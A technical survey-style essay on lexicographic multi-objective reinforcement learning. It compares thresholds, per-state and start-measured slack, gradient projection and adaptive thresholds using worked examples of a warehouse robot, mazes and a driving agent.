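In another task, the agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of being pushed in a random direction. The safest algorithm, a lexicographic form of deep Q-learning, earned no reward. Strict priority may require this in such a grid, because any trip past an unsafe square risks landing on it. The algorithm may also have failed to learn. The other two lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

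Critics of strict priority can point to policy A, under which the robot gives up every parcel for a gain in safety that its designer might not notice. A defender can reply that this is what strict priority means. If the difference of 0.1 stood for one worker's life each year, few people would object to losing the parcels. Anyone who would give up 0.1 of safety for 100 parcels is willing to trade the two objectives, and should not have ranked one strictly above the other.

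The reply is convincing if the designer chose a strict order. It is less convincing if they chose a threshold, since a common reason for using one is that a strict order gives the secondary objectives almost no influence. A designer who sets a threshold of 10 is treating safety above 10 as worth nothing extra. They may have had no view about whether going from 7.9 to 8 is worth 100 parcels, perhaps because they expected the robot to reach 10.

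### Improving one objective at a time

So far, the argument has been about which policy ranks highest. Tercan and Prabhu propose a way to find it without Q-values, which they call the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm. The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, such as the weights of a neural network. For each objective, the algorithm calculates a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that objective fastest. It then repeats four steps:

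1. Go down the ranking to the first objective whose value is below its threshold. If every threshold has been met, take the last objective.
2. Use the gradient of this objective as the proposed direction.
3. Compare the proposed direction with the gradient of each higher-ranked objective in turn. If it threatens to lower one of them, replace it with the nearest direction that doesn't.
4. Check the result against all the higher-ranked objectives again, because correcting for one can undo the correction for another. Stop if it fails the check. Otherwise, change the parameters a little in this direction.

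The third step is the projection. A very small step raises an objective if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the objective's gradient. At exactly 90 degrees, the objective stays level at first, but a longer step can lower it, just as a walker who sets off along the side of a round hill and keeps going straight will soon be lower down. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require an angle of at most 90 degrees minus a safety margin, Δ. The permitted directions form a cone around the gradient, and a larger Δ makes the cone narrower.

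They prove that if every objective is smooth and concave (roughly the shape of a single hill) and the steps are small enough, each step raises the current objective without lowering higher-priority objectives. This continues until the current objective reaches its maximum or no sufficiently safe direction is left. The returns of a neural network policy seldom have such a simple shape, so in practice the algorithm may stop at a lower peak.

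Tercan and Prabhu first try the algorithm on two functions of two parameters, x and y:

F₁ = −4x² − y² + xy

F₂ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 0.5)²

The top objective, F₁, has its maximum of 0 at the origin. F₂ has its maximum of 0 at x = 1 and y = 0.5, but F₁ is −3.75 there. With a threshold of −0.5 for F₁ and a margin Δ of 2 degrees, the algorithm ignores F₂ until F₁ reaches the threshold, and then improves F₂ while keeping F₁ above it.

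The best value of F₂ that this threshold allows is about −0.44, at roughly x = 0.35 and y = 0.39. The algorithm reached only −0.580, with F₁ at −0.450, so it gave up less of F₁ than the threshold allowed. A variant that protects an objective only when it is close to its threshold did slightly better, reaching −0.554 with F₁ at −0.496, but it zigzagged because it repeatedly gave up too much of F₁ and had to correct this.

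### Mazes, fruit trees and later tests

Tercan and Prabhu trained agents by combining the algorithm with REINFORCE, a basic method that estimates gradients from completed episodes. These 2024 agents succeeded in 7 of 10 training runs when the top objective was avoiding penalties, and in 4 of 10 when it was reaching the goal. In the first maze, finishing quickly was the second objective. In a successful run there, the agent first learned to avoid penalties while getting slower, and then became faster.

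In the other maze, each run lasted 4,000 episodes. In one successful run, the agent reached the goal often at first, then less often, then more often again. Tercan and Prabhu attribute the dip to the agent trying policies that avoid penalties by doing nothing. The algorithm is supposed to protect an objective once it has reached its threshold, so the dip shows that this protection is imperfect when the gradients are estimated.

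In the third test, the agent moved through a tree, choosing left or right five times to reach one of 32 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. It had to find the fruit that best fitted the ranking and thresholds. TLQ failed, although it might be expected to do well in a tree that gives rewards only at the end and where every path ends after five choices. A version of the projection with no safety margin also failed. The full algorithm succeeded with a suitable Δ, averaged over three training runs, but its performance depended heavily on the value of Δ.

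Later tests were less favourable. *LPPG-RL* (2025) used the projection algorithm as a baseline in a simulated navigation task with four ranked objectives: stay on the map, avoid an obstacle, reach one goal and then reach another. The algorithm got stuck on the third objective, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of setting thresholds without prior knowledge. Setting the third threshold too high would have this effect, because the algorithm would never move on to the fourth objective, but the paper doesn't establish that this was the cause. In a simpler version with one goal, the algorithm earned more reward for reaching the goal than the paper's own method did, but it ran into the obstacle, even though avoiding it ranked higher.

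The *LPPG-RL* method also projects gradients but has no thresholds to reach. Before each update, it picks an objective at random and searches for the direction closest to that objective's gradient that doesn't lower any higher-ranked objective. A lower-ranked objective can therefore be chosen even while a higher one can still improve. The method completed all the objectives in these tests, which used 10 training runs for each task. Without the random choice, it ended up doing better on the fourth objective than on the third. The evidence comes from the developers of the competing method and covers only small variations on one map.

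### When the top threshold is out of reach

Tercan and Prabhu did not deliberately test an unattainable top threshold, but their pseudocode shows what would happen. The algorithm first finds the highest-ranked objective that is below its threshold. If the top threshold is unattainable, this is always the top objective. No objective ranks above it, so its gradient is not projected. The algorithm therefore follows the top objective's gradient at every step and never uses the others. Tercan and Prabhu confirm in their convergence analysis that the method then reduces to ordinary gradient ascent.

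Raising the threshold for F₁ from −0.5 to +0.5 puts it above F₁'s maximum of 0. The algorithm then moves towards the origin, where F₂ is −(0 − 1)² − (0 − 0.5)² = −1 − 0.25 = −1.25. The next table shows the best value of F₂ that each threshold allows, calculated from the two functions.

| Threshold for F₁ | F₁ at the best point | F₂ at the best point |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | −1.25 |
| −0.01 | −0.01 | −1.09 |
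| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.81 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.44 |

Giving up the first 0.01 of F₁ improves F₂ by about 0.16, roughly 16 times as much. Giving up another 0.4 of F₁, from −0.1 to −0.5, improves F₂ by only 0.37. This happens because a smooth function is almost flat near its maximum, so a small step away from that point reduces F₁ very little. The same step can improve another objective considerably, unless that objective is also at its maximum there. The robot's jump from 100 parcels to none thus has a counterpart in smooth problems, where the last small gain in the top objective tends to require the largest loss in other objectives relative to its size.

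The algorithm also departs from the thresholded order by not using the secondary objectives to break ties. Suppose the top objective were −4x² alone. Every point with x = 0 would then be equally good, and the order would select the one with the best F₂, which is −1 at y = 0.5. But following the gradient of −4x² never changes y, so if the algorithm starts at y = 3, it stays there, and F₂ ends at −1 − 2.5² = −7.25. This is 6.25 lower than under the order's choice, with no gain in the top objective.

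The action filter in Alcaraz's thesis avoids this loss because its fallback passes every action tied for the highest value on to the next objective. This matters for agents that count broken rules, because whole numbers often tie. If the limit is zero violations and every available route breaks exactly one rule, the filter can still pick the fastest route, while the projection algorithm would rank them equally.

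The stopping rule doesn't help either, because it detects conflicts between objectives, and there is no conflict while the agent is still working on its top objective. As the agent approaches the maximum, the gradient shrinks and the steps get shorter, but nothing triggers a move to the next objective. A programmer could add a rule for this, but projecting onto the cone involves dividing by the length of the top objective's gradient, which is zero at the maximum. The algorithm would have to move on slightly before the maximum and accept a margin below the best value.

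Resetting the threshold to exactly the maximum, M, gives the same ranking of policies but doesn't solve the problem. For attainable thresholds, Tercan and Prabhu give an upper limit on the number of steps the algorithm needs to reach the threshold. This limit is inversely proportional to the gap between the threshold and M, so reducing the gap from 0.5 to 0.005 makes the limit 100 times as large. With no gap, the limit is infinite, and the algorithm may approach the threshold forever without reaching it.

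### Single episodes and single answers

An unattainable threshold keeps the secondary objectives from influencing the agent's choices only if the algorithm compares the threshold with the expected return from the start. A TLQ agent instead compares it with the expected return from the current state. After a lucky step, a threshold that was unattainable at the start may become attainable, and the agent may then settle for an action that only just meets it. This leaves its average return on the top objective below the best achievable value. To be sure of maximising that objective, the designer would have to set a threshold that is unattainable in every state.

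The REINFORCE version of the projection algorithm has a similar gap, because it compares the threshold with the total reward of a single episode. An episode that happens to return 16 passes a threshold of 10, so the algorithm uses it to improve the secondary objective. The projection should keep this from harming the top objective, but it relies on a gradient estimated from the same lucky episode.

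In some applications, testing individual outcomes is an advantage. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* trains a language model to solve mathematics problems, using specialist models as teachers. It ranks five qualities of an answer: a correct result, correct reasoning, verification, efficiency and conciseness. For each answer, the method finds the highest-ranked quality on which the answer falls short and trains the model with the teacher for that quality. It also removes any part of that teacher's correction that conflicts with corrections from the teachers for higher-ranked qualities, much as the projection algorithm does with gradients.

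In tests on competition problems, training raised the model's accuracy from 71.1 to 74.8 per cent. An average of 100 per cent was evidently out of reach, and an algorithm that required it before moving on would never have optimised the other qualities. But the method tests each answer separately, so a correct answer can go on to the next test even if the model fails on other problems.

Even so, the lower-ranked qualities gained little. The model kept only 28.0 per cent of the best specialist's improvement in conciseness, compared with 90.6 per cent for accuracy and 88.6 per cent for correct reasoning. On verification and efficiency, it ended up slightly worse than before training. The paper argues that, under the stated ranking, these losses don't outweigh the gains at the top. It also acknowledges that strict routing can starve the teachers for lower-ranked qualities.

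## Accepting a margin below the best achievable value

An agent that maximises its top objective can lose a lot on the others for a tiny gain on that one. Slack, a permitted shortfall from the best achievable value, prevents this. The agent works out the best value it can achieve on the top objective, accepts every option within the slack of that value, and uses its secondary objectives to choose among them. The warehouse robot's safest policy, staying on its charger, scores 8 for safety. With a slack of 0.5, the robot accepts any policy that scores at least 7.5, so it chooses the one that delivers 100 parcels at a safety of 7.9. An error of 0.2 in the learned safety of either policy wouldn't change this choice.

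A threshold set a margin below the best achievable value can always be met, because the best option always passes it. The agent therefore needs no separate fallback rule.

### Absolute and relative slack

Tercan and Prabhu define two forms of slack. In state s, the agent keeps action a if

absolute slack: Q(s, a) ≥ max Q(s, a′) − δ

relative slack: Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − η) · max Q(s, a′)

The maximum is over the actions that the higher-ranked objectives still allow. If the best of these actions has a value of 8, an absolute slack of 0.5 sets the threshold at 7.5, and a relative slack of 0.1 sets it at 7.2.

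Tercan and Prabhu include the relative form for completeness, having found no earlier work that proposes it. Their formula works only for positive values. Suppose each minute of a trip gives a reward of −1 and the fastest route takes 25 minutes. With η at 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 × −25 = −20, which no route can reach. Subtracting η times the absolute size of the best value from the best value instead gives a threshold of −30, or 30 minutes.

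They illustrate the difference between a threshold and slack with two travellers. One needs to arrive within 30 minutes, which is a threshold. The other accepts a trip at most 20% slower than the fastest possible, which is slack. The two requirements are the same only when the fastest route takes 25 minutes.

| Fastest route | "Within 30 minutes" allows | "At most 20% slower" allows |
|---|---|---|
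| 10 minutes | up to 30 minutes | up to 12 minutes |
| 25 minutes | up to 30 minutes | up to 30 minutes |
| 40 minutes | no route | up to 48 minutes |

The first requirement suits someone with a train to catch. The second suits someone who dislikes wasting time but has no appointment.

### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed a planning method with slack for a car that can drive itself only on larger roads. The car has to save time and spare its driver from fatigue. Their method, *lexicographic value iteration*, needs to know the transition probabilities in advance, unlike Q-learning. It works as follows:

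1. Calculate the best achievable value of every state on the first objective, by updating each state's value from those of its possible next states until the values settle.
2. In each state, keep the actions whose value is within a slack η of the best.
3. Do the same for the next objective, using only the actions that remain.

The ranking can depend on the state. Time comes first while the driver is attentive, and fatigue comes first once the driver is tired. Wray and colleagues tested the method on street maps of parts of ten cities and allowed 10 seconds of slack in the expected travel time so that the plan could favour roads where the car can drive itself. On a map of the streets north of Boston Common, the resulting plan took a fairly direct route with an attentive driver and a longer, self-driven route with a tired one. They didn't test a plan without slack for comparison, so the example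 doesn't show how much the 10 seconds contributed. On the largest maps, their method took only slightly longer to compute than a weighted sum. For New York, with 3,608 states, it took about 16,200 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 14,500 for the weighted sum.

The 10 seconds refer to the whole trip, but the filter in step 2 applies at every junction. Wray and colleagues therefore use two quantities: δ, the total loss the designer will accept, and η, the loss allowed in a single decision. They set

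η = (1 − γ) · δ

so with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a total slack of 10 seconds allows a loss of only 0.1 seconds per decision.

### How small concessions add up

An example shows why the allowance per decision has to be so small. Suppose a cleaning robot can remove 1 unit of dirt per step at full power, or 0.9 in quiet mode. Its top objective is to remove dirt, and its second is to keep quiet. The task never ends, and the discount factor is 0.99.

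Always working at full power gives a return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. One step in quiet mode, followed by full power forever, gives 0.9 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.9. The difference is 0.1, so a slack of 0.1 allows quiet mode. But the robot faces the same choice at every step and chooses quiet mode each time, so its actual return is 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90. The loss is 10, which is 100 times the slack.

No larger loss is possible in the long run. Proposition 1 of Skalse and colleagues gives an upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best value of the top objective as training continues:

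loss ≤ slack / (1 − γ)

With a slack of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 10, exactly what the robot loses. It is the sum of one discounted concession per step: 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² and so on. Their proof of convergence to a strictly optimal policy requires a very small slack, but this proposition holds for a slack of any size.

The same limit applies to the second objective, relative to a strict lexicographic order. The proposition doesn't extend to a third objective, because slack on one objective can change which actions pass the next filter. Suppose one action has values (10, 5, 100) on three objectives and another has (9.95, 9, 0). A strict order picks the first action. With a slack of 0.1 on every objective, both actions pass the first filter. The best value on the second objective is then 9, so the first action is eliminated with its 5, and the agent gets 0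 on the third objective instead of 100.

The condition set by Wray and colleagues is the same formula rearranged. To lose no more than 0.1 in total, the cleaning robot would need a slack of 0.001 per step. That rules out quiet mode, although the robot would lose only 0.1 by using it once. Wray and colleagues describe the condition as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice. Tercan and Prabhu think slacks that satisfy it are generally too small to express what a user wants. They report that Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein dropped the condition later in 2015, giving up the guarantee because the algorithm could still be useful without it.

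### A driving agent with slack

Li and Czarnecki replaced fixed thresholds with slack for a different reason. They found that the action values learned by the neural networks in their 2018 driving agent were very inaccurate. Slack cancels any error that is the same for every action. If the network underestimates all actions by the same amount, a fixed threshold may exclude them all, but a threshold set relative to the best action's estimated value falls by that amount too and keeps the same actions.

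The agent drove through a simulated junction of a major and a minor road, with up to 32 surrounding vehicles in view. It chose among nine actions: two lane changes, keeping its speed, and three strengths each of braking and accelerating. It had four objectives, in this order:

1. Fixed rules excluded impossible lane changes, such as moving left where there was no left lane.
2. A learned safety objective gave −1 for a collision, or for being less than three seconds from one with the gap still closing.
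3. A learned traffic-rule objective gave −1 for failing to yield, up to −1 for being in the wrong lane, and −0.02 for failing to proceed with the right of way.
4. Fixed rules for comfort and speed preferred accelerating up to the speed limit and avoided harsh manoeuvres.

Li and Czarnecki used a slack of 0.2 for both learned objectives during training, then adjusted the safety slack by hand before testing. They therefore still had to tune the slack, as they would have had to tune thresholds.

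A slack of 0.2 is large for a safety objective like this. If a collision gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward, the safety value of an action is minus the discounted probability of a collision. The agent may then choose an action that raises this probability by 20 percentage points, and may do so again at the next decision. Li and Czarnecki state the same limit on the total loss as Skalse and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which every policy satisfies in this case because the total loss cannot exceed 1.

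They compared the agent with one that learned from a weighted sum of the same rewards. A third agent added an improved network that also learned to avoid each surrounding vehicle separately. They tested each agent on 1,000 random episodes after up to 30 hours of training.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
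| Ranked objectives with slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked objectives with slack, improved network | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The best agent did about as well on a roundabout it had not been trained on, with collisions in 3.5% of episodes. These results favour ranking the objectives over adding them up, at least with the weights that Li and Czarnecki tried. They provide little evidence about slack itself, because no agent in the comparison used a fixed threshold or a strict order. The fall in collisions from 10.9% to 3.6% came from the change of network.

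### Slack in the maze

Slack fails in the small maze for much the same reason as a fixed threshold. The agent there should go round the penalty square and then step into the goal. Let R be the reward at the goal and γ the discount factor. Tercan and Prabhu derive two conditions on the slack δ:

- At the start, going up is worth γR, and going right, onto the detour, is worth γ³R. To allow the detour, the slack must be at least the difference: δ ≥ Rγ(1 − γ²).
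- Beside the goal, stepping in is worth R and pushing against the wall is worth γR. To exclude the push, the slack must be smaller than the difference: δ < R(1 − γ).

Some value of δ satisfies both conditions only if

Rγ(1 − γ²) < R(1 − γ)

The slack must be at least γR(1 − γ²) and less than R(1 − γ), so a suitable value exists only if the first bound is smaller than the second. Dividing both bounds by R(1 − γ) reduces this condition to γ(1 + γ) < 1, which holds only for γ below (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. With R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the slack would have to be at least 1.71 and less than 1. Designers usually choose a discount factor close to 1, and Tercan and Prabhu treat it as a fixed part of the task.

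A discount factor below 0.62 is necessary but not sufficient. With γ at 0.5 and R at 10, a slack of 4 meets both conditions. But at the start, the agent can also push against the bottom wall, which is worth γ²R = 2.5, while the detour is worth 1.25. Any slack that allows the detour therefore also allows the push. Neither incurs a penalty, so the secondary objective ranks them equally, and an agent that breaks the tie by pushing never leaves the starting square.

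Relative slack has the same weakness. A delay of k moves multiplies the value by γ^k, so the agent accepts it if η is at least 1 − γ^k. With γ at 0.9, the two-move detour needs a relative slack of 0.19, and one push against a wall needs 0.1. Tercan and Prabhu conclude that relative slack limits the length of a detour but not how often the agent takes it. Under either form of slack, the agent recalculates the minimum acceptable value in every state from the best value still available there, so it does not account for earlier delays.

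The longer maze shows a second failure. The maze has four rows of penalty squares, and a sensible agent would go around only the first and last. The table gives the absolute slack needed for each detour, with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Row | Penalty | Value of walking through | Value of going round | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3.874 | 3.138 | 0.736 |
| Second | 4 | 4.783 | 3.874 | 0.909 |
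| Third | 4 | 7.290 | 5.905 | 1.385 |
| Last | 5 | 9.000 | 7.290 | 1.710 |

A slack of 0.8 allows only the first detour. A slack large enough to allow the last detour allows all four, so the agent also goes around the two rows it should cross. Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, because a strict one allows only the last detour. With relative slack, each detour lowers the value by the same 19% of the best value, so the agent takes either all of them or none.

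### Counting the slack from the start

These failures come from granting a fresh slack in every state. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), Miura, Wray and Zilberstein instead measured the slack once, from the starting state. Their planner finds the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve on the first objective, adds the slack, and treats the sum as a limit. It then minimises the second cost within that limit, adds a slack to the result, and continues down the ranking. They credit this procedure to the 2015 paper by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein.

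Suppose each move in the longer maze gives an undiscounted reward of -1. The shortest route takes 10 moves, so a slack of 4 allows 14, enough for two detours. Going around a row avoids a penalty of either 5 or 4, so the planner uses both detours on the rows with the higher penalty. Pushing against a wall would use up moves without avoiding any penalty. In the small maze, with a slack of 2 moves, the planner takes the detour and then steps into the goal.

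Miura and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, the problem always has a best policy that is certain to reach the goal. At least one policy must be certain to reach the goal, and any policy that might never reach it must have an infinite expected cost on the top objective. They consider this guarantee an advantage over fixed constraints, which can leave no feasible policy if the designer sets them too tightly.

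The best policy may have to choose at random. In their example, one route to the goal has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and another route has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy takes the second route 30% of the time, which lowers the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7. The expected first cost stays within the slack, but the actual first cost is 1 on 30% of trips. A designer who cares about each trip may prefer a policy without randomness, but Miura and colleagues cite a proof by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

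Miura and colleagues criticise slack in each state for excluding too many actions, while Tercan and Prabhu show that it can allow too many. Both criticisms are right, but they apply to different slack settings. The tight slack of Wray and colleagues keeps the guarantee but rules out even a single quiet step by the cleaning robot. A slack loose enough to allow that step also allows every later one. Counting slack from the start avoids this problem, but the planner of Miura and colleagues requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know.

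Researchers still allow slack in each state. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) plan routes for a robot that must first minimise the worst single step of the trip and then the total cost. For each objective in turn, the planner keeps the actions whose expected cost is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest.

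Their top objective can favor endless delay even without slack. Once the robot has taken a step that costs 30, further steps costing 30 or less don't raise the maximum, so it can circle forever to avoid a step that costs more. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by setting a deadline, with a very large cost for missing it. The state includes the number of steps left and the highest cost so far. In their first example, the deadline is 200 steps and the cost of missing it is 1,000,000. An action that adds even a 1-in-10,000 chance of missing the deadline then raises the expected cost by about 100, far more than a small tolerance allows.

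The planner was tested in small grids where the robot sometimes slipped into a neighbouring square. The robot had to pass through one of two gateways, with costs of 90 and 30, and it chose the lower-cost one even when minimising the total cost was its second objective. The deadline limits how many concessions the robot can make, but over 200 decisions they could still total 200ε.

Designers may also want to grant slack for some purposes and not for others. A delivery van might be allowed to arrive five minutes late to avoid driving past a school, but not to save fuel. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) arranges objectives in a network and gives each link its own slack, which is the amount the higher objective may lose to benefit the lower one. A network that is a simple chain gives the usual ranking.

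### When the designer needs a fixed level

The main objection to slack is that it removes the fixed standard. Suppose a regulator allows 5 collisions per 10,000 trips, the safest possible policy causes 8, and the designer sets a slack of 1. The agent may then cause up to 9. Its best action passes the filter at every step, and it never checks its actions against the regulator's limit. Skalse and colleagues had in mind a designer who doesn't know how much safety is attainable. A designer who knows how much is required can't rely on slack alone, because an agent that stays within it may still be too dangerous to use.

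One reply is that the designer can check the required level separately, by running the trained agent in test episodes and comparing its average with the limit before deciding whether to deploy it. Training a second agent without slack would also show how much of the shortfall comes from slack. If the limit is 5 collisions, the first agent causes 9, and the second causes 8, slack accounts for 1 of the 4 collisions above the limit, and the environment or the learning method accounts for the other 3. A fixed threshold requires the same check, since it also gives no sign of being out of reach.

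The check shows that the limit is out of reach, but it doesn't justify accepting the ninth collision. Whether the ninth is justified depends on what the agent gains in return and whether the top objective still matters below the required level. Slack is easier to defend when nobody has a fixed level in mind. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use it for agents that pursue a task with an incomplete model of the world and may cause harmful side effects. The agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback, and slack lets it do the task somewhat less well to avoid them. The approach reduced side effects in all three domains they tested.

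A designer can also keep the threshold τ and use slack only as a fallback. The agent aims for τ if it is attainable, and otherwise accepts anything within δ of the best achievable value, M. Under this rule, raising the threshold can make the agent less safe. The warehouse robot can just meet a threshold of 8, and does so by staying on its charger. If the threshold is 8.01 and the slack is 0.5, the robot cannot meet the threshold, so it accepts any safety value of at least 7.5 and goes out to deliver parcels at a safety of 7.9.

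Using the lower of τ and M − δ as the effective threshold removes this reversal, because the robot then delivers parcels in both cases. However, the agent may miss a threshold it could have met if that threshold is within δ of the best achievable value. Both versions require an estimate of M, which an agent doesn't have when it starts learning.

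## Adapting the threshold during learning

An agent could estimate M, the best achievable value of its top objective, while it learns, and adjust its threshold to match. It would start from the level the designer wants. If training suggested that this level was out of reach, the agent would lower the threshold to one it could meet and then turn to its secondary objectives. The designer would not need to know M beforehand.

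Conor Hayes, Howley and Mannion proposed a method of this kind in *Dynamic Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering*, which Underline's *AAMAS 2020* (2020) lists as a talk at a conference on software agents in May 2020. According to *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, the method sets each threshold from evaluations of the system's previous performance. Tercan and Prabhu describe it as a heuristic for tasks with several agents, where the number of thresholds becomes very large. For example, twenty agents with three objectives each have 40 thresholds between them. What one agent can achieve may also depend on what the other 19 do, so a designer can't work out each threshold separately.

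Slack also produces a moving threshold, because the agent measures slack from the best value it currently estimates. Dornheim accordingly describes the driving agent of Li and Czarnecki as using adaptive thresholding. A threshold based on past performance instead follows the returns the agent has actually collected, which can differ widely from its estimates. In the small maze, for example, pushing against the wall beside the goal has a Q-value of 9, but an agent that does so forever collects nothing.

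Measuring actual returns would expose this failure, but lowering the threshold would not correct it. With a threshold of 7.29, the agent in the maze may push against the wall because 9 is more than 7.29. If it then gets a return of 0, the rule would lower the threshold. The lower threshold would still permit every action that 7.29 permitted, and perhaps others, when the agent needs a threshold above 9 in that square.

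### How a weak start lowers the threshold

Even when the action filter works properly, a threshold that follows performance can settle too low. In an invented example, the designer of the warehouse robot wants a safety score of 10, but the best achievable score is 8 and the untrained robot scores 2. After each round of training, the designer measures the robot's average safety and moves the threshold halfway towards it. If the robot is below the new threshold, it spends the next round on safety and gains 1 point. Otherwise, it spends the round delivering more parcels and lets its safety fall to the threshold.

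| Round | Measured safety | New threshold | Next round of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | Safety |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | Safety |
| 3 | 4 | 4.25 | Safety |
| 4 | 5 | 4.625 | Parcels |
| 5 | 4.625 | 4.625 | Parcels |

The robot then stays at 4.625, although it could have reached 8. If it had started at 6, it would have settled at 7.75. If it had started at 2 but gained only half a point per round, it would have settled at about 3.78. So a slow learner ends up with a lower standard than a fast one in the same warehouse.

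A continuous version of the rule shows why. Let x₀ be the initial safety, h the initial gap between the threshold and the safety score, g the gain per round, and κ the rate at which the threshold closes the gap. While the robot trains on safety, the gap shrinks for two reasons: the score rises by g per round, and the threshold falls by κ times the gap. The two meet at

x* = x₀ + (g/κ) · ln(1 + κh/g)

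as long as this is below M. The value of M appears nowhere in the formula, so the meeting point carries no information about what is attainable. As κ approaches zero, x* approaches x₀ + h, which is the original threshold. In the example, with x₀ = 2, h = 8 and g = 1, the robot reaches 8 only if κ is about 0.09 or less, so the threshold may close roughly 9 per cent of the gap in each round. A designer could calculate this limit only by knowing M and the robot's learning speed in advance.

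A threshold that adapts slowly enough has the opposite fault. Once the robot's safety stays at 8, the threshold approaches 8 from above but never reaches it. Any threshold above M selects the safest policy, so the robot stays on its charger and delivers nothing.

The designer might then set the threshold slightly below the latest average, so that the robot can pass. With a margin of 0.1, the robot at 8 has a threshold of 7.9, and it gives up 0.1 of safety for more parcels. The next measurement is 7.9, which lowers the threshold to 7.8. If the robot can always trade a little safety for parcels, its score falls to 6 after 20 rounds. The concessions add up over training, much as they add up over an episode when there is slack in every state.

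### Comparing a model with its own average

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) uses a moving threshold for objectives with continuous scores and a fixed threshold for those with a few discrete scores. The method trains a language model with a specialist teacher for the highest-ranked objective on which an answer falls short. For objectives with continuous scores, it generates several answers to the same problem, and an answer falls short if it scores below the group's average. For objectives with discrete scores, such as correctness, an answer falls short unless it gets the maximum score.

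The paper explains why correctness needs the fixed standard. Suppose the model gives four wrong answers to a hard problem. Each scores 0, so the average is 0 and no answer falls below it. A relative standard would pass all four, and training would move on to making wrong answers better verified or more concise. The fixed standard sends all four to the teacher for correctness. This is the simplest case of the weak-start problem, in which a model's low average sets a low standard.

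Using the group average as the threshold has a drawback for capable models too. Unless all the answers score the same, at least one is below average, however good the group is. If half of the answers fall below average on each of two qualities, independently, only a quarter reach both thresholds. Lower-ranked qualities therefore receive only part of the training, even when the model does well on every higher-ranked quality.

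In a test with three ranked qualities, the trained model kept all of the specialists' gains in accuracy and reasoning quality, but only 46.9 per cent of the gain in conciseness, which ranked last. The group average may have caused part of this loss, but the method also removes any part of a conciseness correction that opposes the higher-ranked teacher.

### Four ways to stop the fall

The designer can base the threshold on the best average so far instead of the latest one, so that the threshold never falls. This prevents the drop from 8 to 6. It doesn't help after a weak start, because with a margin of 0.1, a first measurement of 2 sets the threshold at 1.9. The robot meets that threshold immediately and turns to parcels.

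If the threshold can only rise, a measurement that is too high by chance can also raise it permanently. Suppose the robot's true safety stays at 8 and each measured average has a standard error of 0.2. The highest of 100 such averages will typically be about 8.5, which puts the threshold at 8.4 and sends the robot back to its charger. Averaging over four times as many episodes halves the error but takes four times as long. If the warehouse becomes more dangerous later, the old threshold may be permanently unattainable.

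Setting a minimum for the threshold also offers protection. With a minimum of 6, the robot in the table would keep training on safety until it reached 6, and then stop. Choosing the minimum requires some knowledge of what is attainable, which the adaptive rule was supposed to make unnecessary. A minimum of 9 would bring back the original problem, because 9 is unattainable.

*Learning to Choose* (2026), a paper from a different field, offers one way to choose a minimum. Its system of AI agents selects methods of analysis and rejects a step if its text is not similar enough to what came before. The designers check the initial thresholds against the similarity of unrelated texts from the same field, to ensure that passing requires more than a shared vocabulary. For the robot, the equivalent would be the safety score of an agent that acts at random. This would exclude thresholds that random behavior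 could meet, though the minimum might still be far below an acceptable level of safety.

A third protection, also used in this system, is to wait. The system keeps its hand-set thresholds for the first iterations and adapts them only when it has enough observations. If the robot's designer held the threshold at 10 for six rounds, the robot would reach 8 before the threshold began to move. Six rounds are enough only because the robot gains one point per round; at half a point, it would reach 5. *Learning to Choose* also treats a threshold that falls throughout a session as a warning that the system is becoming more permissive, usually because of gaps in its source material or poor prompts. A designer could likewise have a steadily falling threshold trigger an inspection instead of accepting it as a discovery about the environment.

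Finally, the agent can keep exploring ways to improve its top objective after it has met the threshold. The robot might spend one round in five on safety regardless of its score, which would use a fifth of the training time. Better still, the designer could train a separate agent on safety alone and use its performance as the estimate of M, so that work on parcels can't lower the estimate. This requires a complete extra training run, and the separate agent may still stop improving at 7 because it has not found the policy that scores 8. Exploration outside a simulation can also cause the accidents that the top objective is meant to prevent.

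### Unsolvable or not yet learned

One policy that meets a threshold in enough test episodes shows that the threshold is attainable. Failed training runs, however many, don't show that it is unattainable, because the agent may instead need more training, a different algorithm or better luck.

In Tercan and Prabhu's maze where the top objective was to reach the goal, 6 of the 10 runs failed, although the maze had a solution. If each run fails independently with probability 0.6, five runs in a row will all fail about 8 per cent of the time, and six about 5 per cent. A designer who wants to wrongly reject an attainable threshold at most once in 20 cases therefore needs to see six failures in a row before rejecting it.

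That calculation assumes that runs fail by chance. But thresholded lexicographic Q-learning can fail in the small maze because of the way it filters actions, and then a hundred more runs would fail too. On a new task, the designer also doesn't know the failure rate, because measuring it requires a task that someone has already solved.

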